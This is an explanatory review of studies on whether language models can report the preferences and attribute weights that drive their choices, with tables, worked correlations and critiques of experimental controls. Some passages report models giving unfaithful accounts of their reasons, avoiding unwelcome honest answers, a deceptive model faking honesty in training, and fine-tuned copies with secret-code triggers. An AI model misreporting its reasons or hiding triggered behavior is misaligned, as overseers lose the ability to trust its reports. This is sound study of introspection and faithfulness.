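The correlation between learned and target weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The fine-tuning had largely worked, though neither model matched its targets exactly.

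### How well the models reported their weights

Plunkett and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models about the weights. The prompt again presented two options and a character to imagine, but told the model to state how heavily it had weighed each of the five features, from −100 to 100, without revealing its decision. They wanted the model to make a choice without writing down an answer it could look back on. They asked ten times for each character, each time in a new context window, and averaged the answers.

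| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights and target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports by the original model, without the fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model's learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The models' reports were clearly related to their choices, even though nobody had trained the models to report anything. Atkinson and colleagues later found the same effect in large open models. But the reports were far from exact. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation that one set of numbers accounts for in the other, was 29% for GPT-4o and 25% for GPT-4o-mini, so a user who relied on a single reported weight would often be misled.

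The true correlations are probably somewhat higher than these figures, because fifty choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, and random error in either set of numbers lowers a correlation.

### What the design rules out

The design excludes the most obvious ways a model could give an accurate report without knowing anything about its own preferences. The weights are random, so common sense about vacuum cleaners or condos doesn't help. Choices and reports take place in separate context windows, so the model can't infer the weights by looking back at its choices. It also can't repeat stated weights from the fine-tuning data, which contained none.

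The fine-tuned models did not fully adopt the target weights and may have kept some of their earlier, common-sense preferences. If so, reports based on common sense would match part of their behavior. To test this, the researchers asked the same questions of the original models, which share this common sense but had never seen the characters' choices. The last row of the table shows that common sense helps little. For GPT-4o, the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.19, which suggests that it contributes slightly, but far too little to explain 0.54.

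Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are generally sceptical of claims that language models introspect, yet they call this the "most carefully controlled positive result" in the literature. They agree that the models could not have inferred the weights from the prompt, but add that this gives the models an advantage only over an observer limited to one context window. Anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate the weights, as the original researchers did.

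An outsider could run the same regression on Macbeth's 50 training choices and estimate his weights almost as well. So if privileged access means knowing something that an outsider with the same training data could not know, Experiment 1 does not show that the models have it. They may have inferred Macbeth's preferences from many examples of his choices, much as a reader might.

The use of characters makes this reading more tempting, since a statement about Macbeth's taste in condos seems to be about Macbeth and not about GPT-4o. The characters were there to help keep the 100 sets of preferences apart and to avoid a conflict with any earlier training to deny having preferences. The same group has since run similar experiments in which the model makes its own choices, with similar results.

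The experiment also tests only whether a model can report its stable dispositions. The researchers averaged each report over ten pairs of options and compared the average with weights estimated from 50 other decisions. A model could do well on this test and still be unable to report what led it to a particular choice. Singh and colleagues raise this point and, like Plunkett and colleagues, leave open whether the models monitor their decision process or retrieve a stored description of it.

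### Training on correct reports

In Experiment 2, Plunkett and colleagues took the models that had learned the 100 characters' preferences and fine-tuned them again on a much smaller set of 50 examples, one for each of the first 50 characters. Each prompt was the question from Experiment 1, and the correct response listed the character's five target weights.

The researchers then tested the models on the other 50 characters, for whom the models had seen many choices but no correct reports. They swapped the two halves, repeated the procedure, and averaged the results. Without the swap, the outcome might have depended on which characters were tested.

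After training on reports, the correlation between reported and learned weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The reports accounted for about 55% of the variation in the learned weights, roughly twice as much as before. This training might also have changed the models' choices, so the researchers estimated the weights again from choices made after it.

The researchers used the target weights as labels to avoid teaching the model a shortcut, although an accurate report states the weights a model really uses, which they had already estimated. Suppose Macbeth's target weight for floor area is −30, but the model retains some of the common preference for more space and ends up with −15. Other learned weights would have shifted towards popular taste in the same way. If the labels had contained these shifts, a model could have learned to move all its answers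 towards what most people like. Its reports on the remaining characters would then have become more accurate, even if it had gained no information about their instilled preferences. The target weights are random, so they contain no such pattern.

The drawback is that the labels are slightly wrong. Even if GPT-4o reported every target weight perfectly, its reports would correlate with its behavior at only 0.84, and GPT-4o-mini's would at 0.87. The correlations of 0.74 and 0.75 are high compared with those figures.

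What the models learned from the training is less clear. The 50 examples contain no information about the weights of the characters in the test, so the models must have made better use of something they had already learned. Perhaps the training strengthened a connection between the preferences that guide a model's choices and what it says about them. But it may also have taught the models how to use the scale. When asked in the prompt "how heavily" it weighed each feature, a model could easily give a high positive number to a feature it strongly avoids. About half the weights in the training examples were negative, which would quickly correct this mistake. Users would benefit from either improvement, but learning to use a scale would be a much smaller advance in self-knowledge.

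### Comparison with people

Plunkett and colleagues say that the trained models did about as well as people, and they give the highest correlation observed in people as about 0.80. That figure comes from earlier research on human choices, whose results are more complicated than this comparison suggests.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues recruited 300 people for each of three studies. The participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two movies, each with nine features, and then rated how heavily they had weighed each feature. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices, allowing for people's frequent use of simplifications, such as looking at only one feature.

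For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine estimated ones. The average was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of movies. The best human result is therefore 0.86, not 0.80. Both averages for homes were higher than experts expected: 147 decision scientists who were told about those studies predicted 0.44 on average.

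Plunkett and colleagues pooled the weights of all the characters and calculated one correlation, so their results for the models are not directly comparable with these averages. Morris and colleagues also analyzed all their participants together, which is closer to that method, and found standardized slopes of 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52. On this measure, the models were near the lowest human result before self-report training and level with the highest after it.

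About half of the participants in the studies of homes had an easier task, because they relied on a single feature and only had to name it to score close to 1. Without such participants, the slopes fall to 0.44, 0.58 and 0.43. People who weighed several features therefore did about as well as the models did before training, and clearly worse than the trained models.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. People reported preferences they already had and could remember the choices they had just made. The models had no record of their choices in front of them, but in Experiment 2 they had been trained on 50 examples of correct answers, and the people had no such training. The comparison gives a sense of how accurate the reports are, but it doesn't show that models and people arrive at them in the same way.

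As a stricter control in the human research, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person, who earned more money for estimating the participant's weights accurately. These observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants' own. People evidently knew something about their preferences that an attentive observer could not infer from their choices.

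Plunkett and colleagues' control models had not seen any of the characters' choices, so they had much less information than these observers. A closer equivalent to the observers would be a second model that reads Macbeth's 50 training choices in its prompt and estimates his weights from them. Human observers reached 0.63 for homes just by studying choices, so correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 alone do not show that a model has special access to what happens inside it.

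### Predicting an arbitrary word

Models can also learn to report much simpler habits without practice at reporting. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) give a general definition of introspection based on a model's policy, π, which gives the probability of each possible next word given the text so far. A model can introspect on a fact about its policy, such as the second word of its answer to a question, if it can state that fact without writing out the answer first.

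In one experiment, Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its response was one of 50 arbitrary labels. The training included no questions about the model itself. Afterwards, they asked it questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" and allowed it to reply only with one of the 50 labels. It predicted both words better than it had before the fine-tuning. They suggest that models learn to answer questions about a prompt with what they would say to that prompt, and that this could explain why models can predict their own responses without being trained to.

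The result for the first word has a simpler explanation. A model that had only learned to begin its replies with a certain label could begin its answer to the researchers' question the same way, and its prediction would be correct. This explanation works less well for the second word, because the model has to begin its answer with a label it learned to put second. Even then, limiting the answers to the 50 labels makes the task easier than an open question would be.

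Like Binder's self-prediction test, this experiment also concerns what a model will say and not why it says it.

Naphade and colleagues also tested models on their ordinary behavior, with no added fine-tuning. The tasks included predicting a given word of an answer, predicting the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length, and recognizing which of several similar questions had led to a response. On average, models predicted their own behavior better than other models could. But models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on the others. For example, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored best at predicting words and reasoned choices but was well behind the leader at recognizing the question.

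## How well models report existing preferences without training

Native preferences have no target weights, so researchers can only compare a model's reports with weights estimated from its choices. Plunkett and colleagues did this for 100 characters who did not appear in the fine-tuning. Before any self-report training, reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini, slightly lower than for instilled preferences. However, both models had already been fine-tuned to instill other preferences, so these figures don't quite describe an ordinary released model.

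### Naming the attribute that decided a choice

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested released models without further fine-tuning. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, Qwen3-14B, and Mistral's Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning before the answer.

In each problem, the model chooses between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. The prompt gives each option a rating of low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs are efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option is better on at least one attribute, so there is always a trade-off. The model has to pick the option that would most improve an outcome over five years, such as patients' health. It replies with a letter and the most important attribute, for example "A. Safety."

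For each theme, Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate the weights behind a model's choices and another 100 to test them. They presented every problem in four arrangements, changing the order of the attributes and swapping the two options, and sampled three answers to each. They then fitted a logistic regression like the one Plunkett used, with low, medium and high coded as −1, 0 and 1 and an extra term for any general tendency to pick A. Each attribute contributes its weight times the difference between A's level and B's. The attribute that contributes most to the option the regression predicts is the "driver" of the choice. Here is an example with invented weights and no general tendency to pick A:

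| Attribute | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | High | Medium | +1 | +1.2 |
| Safety | 0.9 | Low | High | −2 | −1.8 |
| Durability | 0.5 | Low | Medium | −1 | −0.5 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **−1.1** |

A total of −1.1 gives A a probability of 25%, so the regression predicts B. The driver is safety. Efficacy has a larger weight, but it favors A. If the model answers "B. Durability", the regression has predicted the choice correctly, but the model's report doesn't match the driver.

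On the test problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. Equal weights predicted only 69%, so the estimated weights at least partly captured how the models chose. But the models named the driver in only 61.0% of answers. The table shows averages over the three themes.

| Model | Choices predicted, without → with reasoning | Named attribute matched driver, without → with reasoning |
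|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87% → 86% | 70% → 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83% → 80% | 48% → 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% → 82% | 60% → 69% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77% → 65% | 56% → 44% |

Within single themes, the match ranged from 37% (GPT-5-nano without reasoning, on software) to 85% (GPT-5-mini with reasoning, on policy). Reasoning improved the match in every theme for three of the models. Ministral's match was lower with reasoning in every theme, but its two settings are differently trained versions of the model, so reasoning may not be the cause.

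### What a 61% match means

Some mismatches occur because the driver, by definition, always favors the option that the regression predicts. If the model chooses the other option and names one of that option's advantages, the answer counts as a mismatch. The regression was wrong about a fifth of the time, so this could happen often. Assuming the models always named an advantage of the option they chose, their reports matched the driver in about 76% of the cases where the regression predicted the choice correctly. The same problem probably explains part of Ministral's decline, since its choices also became much harder to predict.

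However, guessing would succeed more often than the 25% expected from picking one of four attributes at random. The model states its choice first and can see both options, so it can easily find an attribute on which the chosen option is better. If the three levels are equally likely, each option has exactly one advantage in about a quarter of the problems, which leaves only one sensible attribute to name. A model that made the same choices and named one of the chosen option's advantages at random would name the attribute that drove the choice roughly half the time, so 61% is a modest result by comparison.

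Two attributes can also contribute almost equally, in which case naming the second is weak evidence of misreporting. Freedman and Toni sorted the answers by the gap between the two largest contributions, this time defining the driver by the option the model actually chose. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of answers in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11% in the quarter with the largest.

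The driver is inferred from a simple formula in which each step on an attribute always adds the same amount and attributes never interact. Using two more flexible formulas changed the driver in about 4% and 7% of cases but left the overall match rate almost unchanged. Results were similar for a six-attribute problem about protecting a hospital from cyberattacks, where the named attribute matched the driver in 64% of answers for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3-14B, both without reasoning.

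To check whether the driver influenced choices, Freedman and Toni either removed one attribute from the prompt or set it to medium for both options. They examined 314 cases in which the model named something other than the driver.

| Change to the prompt | Choice changed when applied to the driver | Choice changed when applied to the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute removed | 59% | 36% |
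| Attribute set to medium for both options | 60% | 31% |

When the regression and the model disagreed, the regression was usually better at identifying what mattered. The attribute the model named may also have had some influence, but some of the choices that changed would probably have changed anyway. Across all the models, two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time when the prompt was rearranged or sampled again.

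In a control version of the drug problems, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named it in at most 0.3% of answers, and the regression identified it as the driver in at most 1.6%. So the models did not name attributes arbitrarily. But anyone could guess that a label's border has no effect on patients, so passing this test does not require self-knowledge.

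### Comparing stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people express in words, and revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote 23 general questions about principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and paired each with several specific scenarios. They asked each general question in ten wordings, then compared how often a model favored a principle in its answers with how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini, on a scale from 0 to 1. They left Claude out because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

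Not all of this difference is misreporting, because one question asks whether people value physical attractiveness over financial success in a partner, and a model can answer that correctly while choosing differently itself. The scenarios based on this question are better evidence of misreporting. GPT chose the more attractive of two women when playing Peter, but the higher-earning of two men when playing Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter. It explained Kate's choice by citing compatibility and financial stability, and did not mention gender, the only thing the researchers had changed.

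Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that Gu's scenarios are hypothetical, so the models never face the consequences of their choices. Wang and colleagues made the choices more realistic by having 20 models choose between tasks and then begin the chosen task, but they did not ask the models to report the preferences behind those choices.

How well a model's stated preferences match its choices also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions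 and the researchers ignored those answers, so forcing a choice can make a model appear to misreport a preference that it hardly has. When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation often fell to zero or below.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested numerical reports in a setting with higher stakes. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 estimated the probability p that a patient had a disease. In a separate prompt they either diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers assumed that a model picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

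- diagnosing the disease costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out costs p × the cost of a missed case
- deferring has a fixed cost

Suppose the probability of disease, p, is 0.2, and a model assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 2 to a missed case and 0.5 to deferring. Ruling out the disease then has the lowest expected loss, 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the model reports a loss of 5 for a missed case, the expected loss of ruling out the disease would appear to be 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and someone relying on the report would wrongly predict that the model defers. In the study, all the models exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed case than a false alarm.

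Costs estimated from the models' choices accounted for 61–82% of their decisions. The costs that the models reported for the task in general accounted for 24–58%, and those they reported for specific patients accounted for 28–60%. Choosing one of the three actions at random would match 33% of decisions. The estimated costs have an advantage because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, whose estimated costs accounted for 82% of its decisions while its general report accounted for 24%. The models' preferences also changed with the prompt. They deferred less when it included a probability estimate, so a report that was correct for one prompt could be wrong for another.

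### Common sense as an alternative explanation

A model may report a native preference accurately without having any information about itself. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarizes a similar argument about people, made by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977. They argued that people often explain their judgments using general theories about what influences such judgments, and are right when the theory happens to be right. Likewise, a model that has learned that most people like high ceilings may use that knowledge both to choose condos and to say that it values high ceilings. Instilling preferences with random weights rules out this explanation, but it remains possible for native preferences.

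A small calculation shows how far common sense could go. Suppose that each native weight is s + u, where s is what common sense would predict and u is the model's own departure from it, unrelated to s. If the model simply reports s and knows nothing about u, its reports will correlate with its real weights at

√( variance of s / (variance of s + variance of u) )

Common sense alone could produce GPT-4o's correlation of 0.46 if it accounted for just 21% of the variation in the weights, and it may well account for more than that when the task is to guess which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o relied on common sense, because random error in its reports would also lower the correlation.

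Atkinson and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Before any fine-tuning, all but the smallest of their Qwen3 models reported the weights behind their choices better than chance, and larger models did so more accurately. The researchers suggest that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. When they trained the models on random preferences, the choices changed to fit the new weights, but agreement between choices and reports fell, and it began to recover only in the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. Agreement would fall if the reports still followed common sense when the choices no longer did. However, two of the smaller models ended up with clearly negative correlations, which this explanation does not predict and the researchers could not explain.

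Common sense predicts a model's preferences better when models have similar preferences. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, with possible actions that each expressed one of ten basic values, such as security or achievement. The rates at which models chose each value correlated at 0.99 or higher between every pair of models, and the models' average rates correlated at 0.99 with the average rates of 47 people. A description of the average person's choices would therefore fit any of these models almost perfectly. However, two AI models wrote the possible actions, so the similarity may partly reflect that some actions were better advice.

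The models also completed a standard questionnaire about their values. Their answers correlated at 0.91 with people's answers but at only 0.32 with their own choices. People's answers correlated at 0.41 with their own choices. The models thus reproduced what people say about their values, what people choose, and the gap between the two. This would make sense if the models had learned to describe themselves from human writing.

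Freedman and Toni also asked the same models, in a separate conversation, to rate how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The attribute with the strongest rating matched the driver in 61.3% of cases, almost exactly as often as the one that models named after choosing. So there was no sign that, on average, having just made the decision helped models name the driver. But the ratings could still reflect a model's own weights. To separate those from common sense, researchers could have a different model rate the attributes from the same information, as *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* recommends.

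*The Quine Test* (2026) tests whether a model's description of itself helps another model make the same choices. On 110 forced choices, descriptions of native preferences improved the match by less than 0.01, while a list of the first model's actual answers improved it by 0.097. When a model had received its preferences through an explicit policy, its self-description worked almost as well as the policy. Native self-descriptions may contain little that another model would not already assume. However, descriptions based on the first model's recorded choices did no better, so the problem may be that native preferences are hard to put into words, rather than that the model lacks self-knowledge.

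Unusual preferences would provide a better test, and Wang and colleagues found a good candidate. All 20 of their models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. When such a question was compared with an otherwise similar one, a model would pass over it about 86% of the time. Common sense suggests that a helpful assistant would not do this, so a model that relied on common sense to report its preferences would probably deny this one.

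## Testing whether the training carries over to existing preferences

In their third experiment, Plunkett and colleagues tested whether training a model to report instilled preferences also makes it better at reporting preferences it already had. They started with the models from Experiment 1, which had learned the preferences of 100 characters but had not been trained to report them.

### The experiment and its result

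The researchers added 100 new characters, each with a new type of decision. One was Jean Valjean, who chooses between cereals. None of them appeared in any of the fine-tuning, so a model choosing for Valjean had to rely on what it already assumed about him and about cereals. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Each model made 100 choices for each new character, or 10,000 in total.
2. A logistic regression estimated the native weights behind those choices.
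3. The researchers asked for the weights directly, with the same question as before.
4. They fine-tuned each model on 100 correct reports, one for each of the original characters, and asked again about the new ones.

The self-report training was very small. The models went through the 100 examples three times, one example at a time, for a total of 300 updates. No example mentioned Valjean or any other new character.

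| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reported and native weights, before training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Correlation after training | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Share of variation accounted for, before training | 21% | 16% |
| Share after training | 50% | 49% |

For the two models together, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.21 to 0.35, so chance variation between features probably doesn't explain it. But the interval comes from a regression over the individual weights, so it doesn't cover how much the gain might vary between training runs.

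The correlations rose by 0.25 and 0.30, compared with 0.20 and 0.25 in Experiment 2, where the preferences were instilled. The comparison is rough, because Experiment 2 used only 50 training examples at a time and the models started from a higher level. Still, there is no sign that the benefit was smaller for native preferences. If the models had learned to report instilled preferences by relying on some trace left by fine-tuning, the benefit probably would have shrunk, because Valjean's preferences had no such trace.

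The native weights are estimates. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to choose by a weighted sum for the original characters, but a model may choose cereals in some other way, for example by rejecting anything above a certain price. Freedman and Toni checked their estimated weights by predicting choices on new problems, whereas Plunkett and colleagues report no such check for native weights. The correlation of 0.71 between the reports and the estimates is somewhat reassuring, because it would be unlikely if the estimates were mostly noise.

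### Why random labels strengthen the case

GPT-4o probably uses common sense to choose between cereals, so training that rewarded common-sense answers would make its reports more accurate without giving it any information about itself.

The training labels were the random target weights, so they could not have taught the model to answer from popular taste. A model that did so during training would have got the direction wrong about half the time, and the training would have corrected it. Some features, such as noise, may appear in more than one type of decision, but their weights were random, so the model had no consistent direction to learn. If anything, the training should have discouraged answers based on popular taste. Reports of native preferences still became more accurate, which is the best evidence that the training taught something more general.

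In a later summary of the study, the researchers conclude that the models were learning "some more general ability or tendency" to report accurately how they made tradeoffs. Singh and colleagues also take the improvement on native weights as a sign that the training generalizes.

For the instilled preferences, one possible explanation was that fine-tuning on a character's choices stored a description of his preferences. Testing native preferences also rules this out, because nobody fine-tuned the models on Valjean's choices. A stored description of his tastes would have to come from somewhere else. Pretraining is an obvious candidate, because it includes a lot of text about what people look for in a cereal.

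It is also debatable whose preferences these are. Plunkett and colleagues describe them as the model's "native beliefs" about what the characters might prefer. A report of how heavily the model weighed sugar when choosing for Valjean is therefore close to an opinion about Valjean. Their later experiments without characters don't settle this. The researchers reported similar results but published no figures, and they did not say whether those experiments included native preferences.

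### The control that no longer works

In Experiment 1, the researchers ruled out common sense as an explanation by questioning the original models, whose reports hardly matched the instilled weights. Experiment 3 has no equivalent control. The original GPT-4o probably makes much the same choices for Valjean as the fine-tuned version, so its reports should match the native weights to some extent whether or not they draw on self-knowledge. The separate context windows still prevent a model from inferring its preferences from its earlier choices, but it could guess them.

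Common sense alone could produce GPT-4o's final correlation of 0.71 only if it accounted for about 50% of the variation in the native weights, compared with 21% for the starting correlation. That is a much stronger requirement, though not an absurd one for cereals and similar products. Nobody has published an estimate of the actual share.

Training on random labels could improve answers based on common sense by teaching the model how to use the scale. A model can encode what matters in a cereal but express it badly, for instance by giving every feature a number between 70 and 90. After training on 100 examples that use the whole scale, it might spread its answers out, though their content would still come from common sense.

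A comparison with another model, like the one Binder and colleagues made for self-prediction, would help to separate the two. Plunkett and colleagues did not train a second model for this purpose. That model would need the same training on reports and would then estimate GPT-4o's native weights. If it did as well as GPT-4o, the training would not have drawn on information available only to GPT-4o.

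A rough version needs no new training. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both practiced on reports about the original characters, and both then reported weights for the new ones. Researchers could compare each model's reports with the other's choices. The paper doesn't give this comparison. A more precise version would fit

reported weight = a × native weight + b × outsider's estimate + error

If *a* is close to zero, the model's report contains nothing about its own preferences that the outsider couldn't have guessed. If self-report training raises *a*, the model has become better at reporting what is particular to it. This test requires the outsider's estimate to be a good measure of common sense. If the estimate were noisy, the native weight would still reflect some common sense that the estimate missed, and *a* would be positive even if the model were reporting only common sense. Averaging the estimates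 of several models or people would reduce this problem.

### The missing starting point

Plunkett and colleagues don't report how accurately GPT-4o described its native preferences for the new characters before the preference training. Some of the improvement might therefore reverse a loss of accuracy that the preference training caused.

This is worth checking because Atkinson and colleagues found that agreement between choices and reports fell when they trained Qwen3 models on random preferences. They measured this on the characters in the training, for whom the models' choices had changed, so it doesn't show that reports about new characters would get worse too. But training a model on arbitrary preferences for Macbeth and 99 other characters might well make it less certain about the preferences of a character outside the training, such as Valjean.

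They also found that a model can give poor reports while having the information for better ones. During the training of Qwen3-32B, its immediate answers were inaccurate for a long period, but the same versions of the model stayed comparatively accurate throughout when the researchers let them reason before answering. This was a single training run, and a model that reasons at length may work out its preferences by imagining a few choices. Still, a low score before self-report training doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacked the knowledge.

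### Learning to use minus signs

As with instilled preferences, the training may only have taught the models how to use the scale. The question doesn't explain what a negative number means, so a model that strongly avoids sugar could answer 80 when the researchers' scale requires −80.

Here is an example with invented weights for a cereal. The third column shows a model that reports the exact size of each weight but leaves out the signs. The fourth shows a model that reports the correct signs but always answers 50 or −50.

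| Feature | Native weight | Report without signs | Report of direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Sugar | −80 | 80 | −50 |
| Fiber | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Price | −30 | 30 | −50 |
| Crunchiness | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| **Correlation with native weights** | | **0.17** | **0.93** |

To get the first correlation, subtract each column's average from its entries, then multiply the two columns together row by row and add up the products. This gives 1,200. The squared entries add up to 19,320 for the native weights and 2,600 for the reports, so

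r = 1,200 / √(19,320 × 2,600) = 0.17

Now suppose the model learns from its training examples to put a minus sign in front of features it prefers less of. Its report becomes exactly right and the correlation rises from 0.17 to 1, although the model has learned nothing new about how much any feature matters.

The models can't have left out every minus sign, unless most of their native weights were positive. If half the weights were negative and a model left out every minus sign, the expected correlation would be about zero, well below the 0.46 and 0.40 that the models scored before training. But leaving out some of the minus signs would be enough to produce scores like these. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that reports every size perfectly but leaves out six in ten of the minus signs will score about 0.47.

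Some evidence from other models counts against this explanation. Atkinson and colleagues used the same wording, and their best version of Qwen3-32B reached a correlation of 0.83 on instilled preferences without any self-report training. It could not have done so if it had regularly left out the signs, so the question doesn't mislead every model.

Untrained models also make mistakes unrelated to signs. Freedman and Toni had models rate each attribute but added the signs themselves, based on which option was better on that attribute. This made sign errors impossible, but the attribute with the strongest rating was the one that drove the choice in only 61% of cases. If GPT-4o makes similar mistakes, correcting its signs would leave many of its errors in place, which would be consistent with a final score of 0.71 rather than close to 1.

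Another problem, visible in the last column of the table, is that a model can score very well even if it can't report the sizes of its weights, because most of the variation in weights from −100 to 100 is between positive and negative ones. If the weights are evenly spread, a model that reports only each weight's direction (positive or negative) and always gets it right has an average correlation of about 0.87. The correlation is 0.46 if 77% of the directions are right and 0.71 if 91% are. GPT-4o's whole improvement could therefore come from getting more directions right.

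Instilled preferences have random directions, but the directions of many native preferences are easy to guess. For example, nearly everyone would rather pay less, so a model that reports this common preference as its own will usually be right about its choices.

This possibility hasn't been tested yet. The paper's statistics don't separate errors of direction from errors of size, but Plunkett and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could count how many reported signs were wrong before and after training. Anyone could also ignore the signs in both sets of weights and check whether the sizes alone match better after training. In the invented example, the sizes match perfectly from the start, so this second check would show no improvement. Researchers could also tell an untrained model in the question that a negative number means it prefers less of the feature. If its accuracy rose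 to about 0.7, the training would have done little more than clarify the instructions.

Correct signs in GPT-4o's reports would help a user who wants to know how it chooses cereals, regardless of how the model learned to produce them. How it learned matters more for the broader hopes for this training, because a model that has only learned to use the scale will be no better at reporting whether a user's suggestion influenced its diagnosis.

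### Whether the reports follow the model's current choices

Reports and choices can also come to agree because the choices change. Any fine-tuning may alter behavior outside its examples, so training on arbitrary weights for Macbeth could have shifted how the models choose for Valjean. It is unclear from the paper whether the researchers re-estimated the native weights after the self-report training. If they did, part of the gain could come from choices that had moved toward the reports. Otherwise, the trained model's reports match the choices of an earlier version, and its current choices might be somewhat different.

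In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of check that would help here. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint about the correct option, were removed. The labels came from the original model's behavior. They also penalized changes in that behavior during training, but it still shifted a little, so the correct explanation for the trained model sometimes differed from the one for the original.

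In these cases, the trained model's explanation could match only one of the two versions. It matched the trained model's current behavior 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgments of stories told in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. The models were evidently not just repeating what they had learned about the original. When Guo and colleagues left out the penalty, however, behavior changed more, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

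Plunkett and colleagues used OpenAI's standard fine-tuning settings and mention no such penalty. After only 300 updates on other characters, the models' choices for Valjean may have hardly changed. To check, researchers could estimate the native weights before and after the training and look at the features whose weights differ. If the model's reports match the later weights on those features, that would be good evidence that it describes its current preferences. Common sense could not easily explain the match, because fine-tuning a model doesn't change popular taste in cereals.

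### How far the result reaches

Experiment 3 changed the products and the origin of the preferences, and kept everything else the same. The models still chose between two consumer goods or services and answered the same question in the same format, with five numbers between −100 and 100. Plunkett and colleagues tested two models, both released by OpenAI in 2024.

They did not test other kinds of process and are cautious about whether the training carries over to them. In their later summary, they write that the training "likely doesn't yet generalize very far" and that buying decisions are not the most important ones a language model makes. They were working on examples more relevant to safety and on a more varied set of training tasks. They also warn that the method will not help with a model that is already deceptive and knows enough about its situation to fake honesty during training.

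Singh and colleagues raise the more general concern that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism that works only for the task it was trained on, when researchers are looking for a general capacity. Experiment 3 shows that what the models learned extends beyond instilled preferences, but it could still be limited to stating attribute weights on this particular scale.

There seems to be no published replication of the result. In the closest follow-up, Atkinson, Plunkett and colleagues repeated the first experiment on open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. They did not train any model on correct reports, so their results don't show whether such training transfers. But they did build most of what a replication would need, including the characters, the questions and a way to instill preferences in models that anyone can download. A new study would have to add the self-report training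 and a set of characters the models had never seen, and it could measure the original model's accuracy before any fine-tuning.

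## Adapters trained on implanted behaviors and tested on behaviors already present

Other researchers have trained models to describe their own behavior in sentences instead of numbers, which allows much more varied training examples. Like Plunkett, these researchers get their labels by implanting each behavior themselves.

### An early version that did not transfer

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model. Each copy kept bringing up one topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt contained a secret code. The researchers then trained a single LoRA adapter on 4,660 of the copies to make each one name its topic. An automated judge scored the answers from the other 100 copies at an average of 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

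The researchers trained another adapter to summarize the news stories used to fine-tune a different set of copies. It scored 4.22 on new copies of that kind but only 1.22 on the copies with hidden topics. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news copies. The 1.22 and 1.25 are close to what the models scored without an adapter. When the researchers trained an adapter to name the secret code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test copies.

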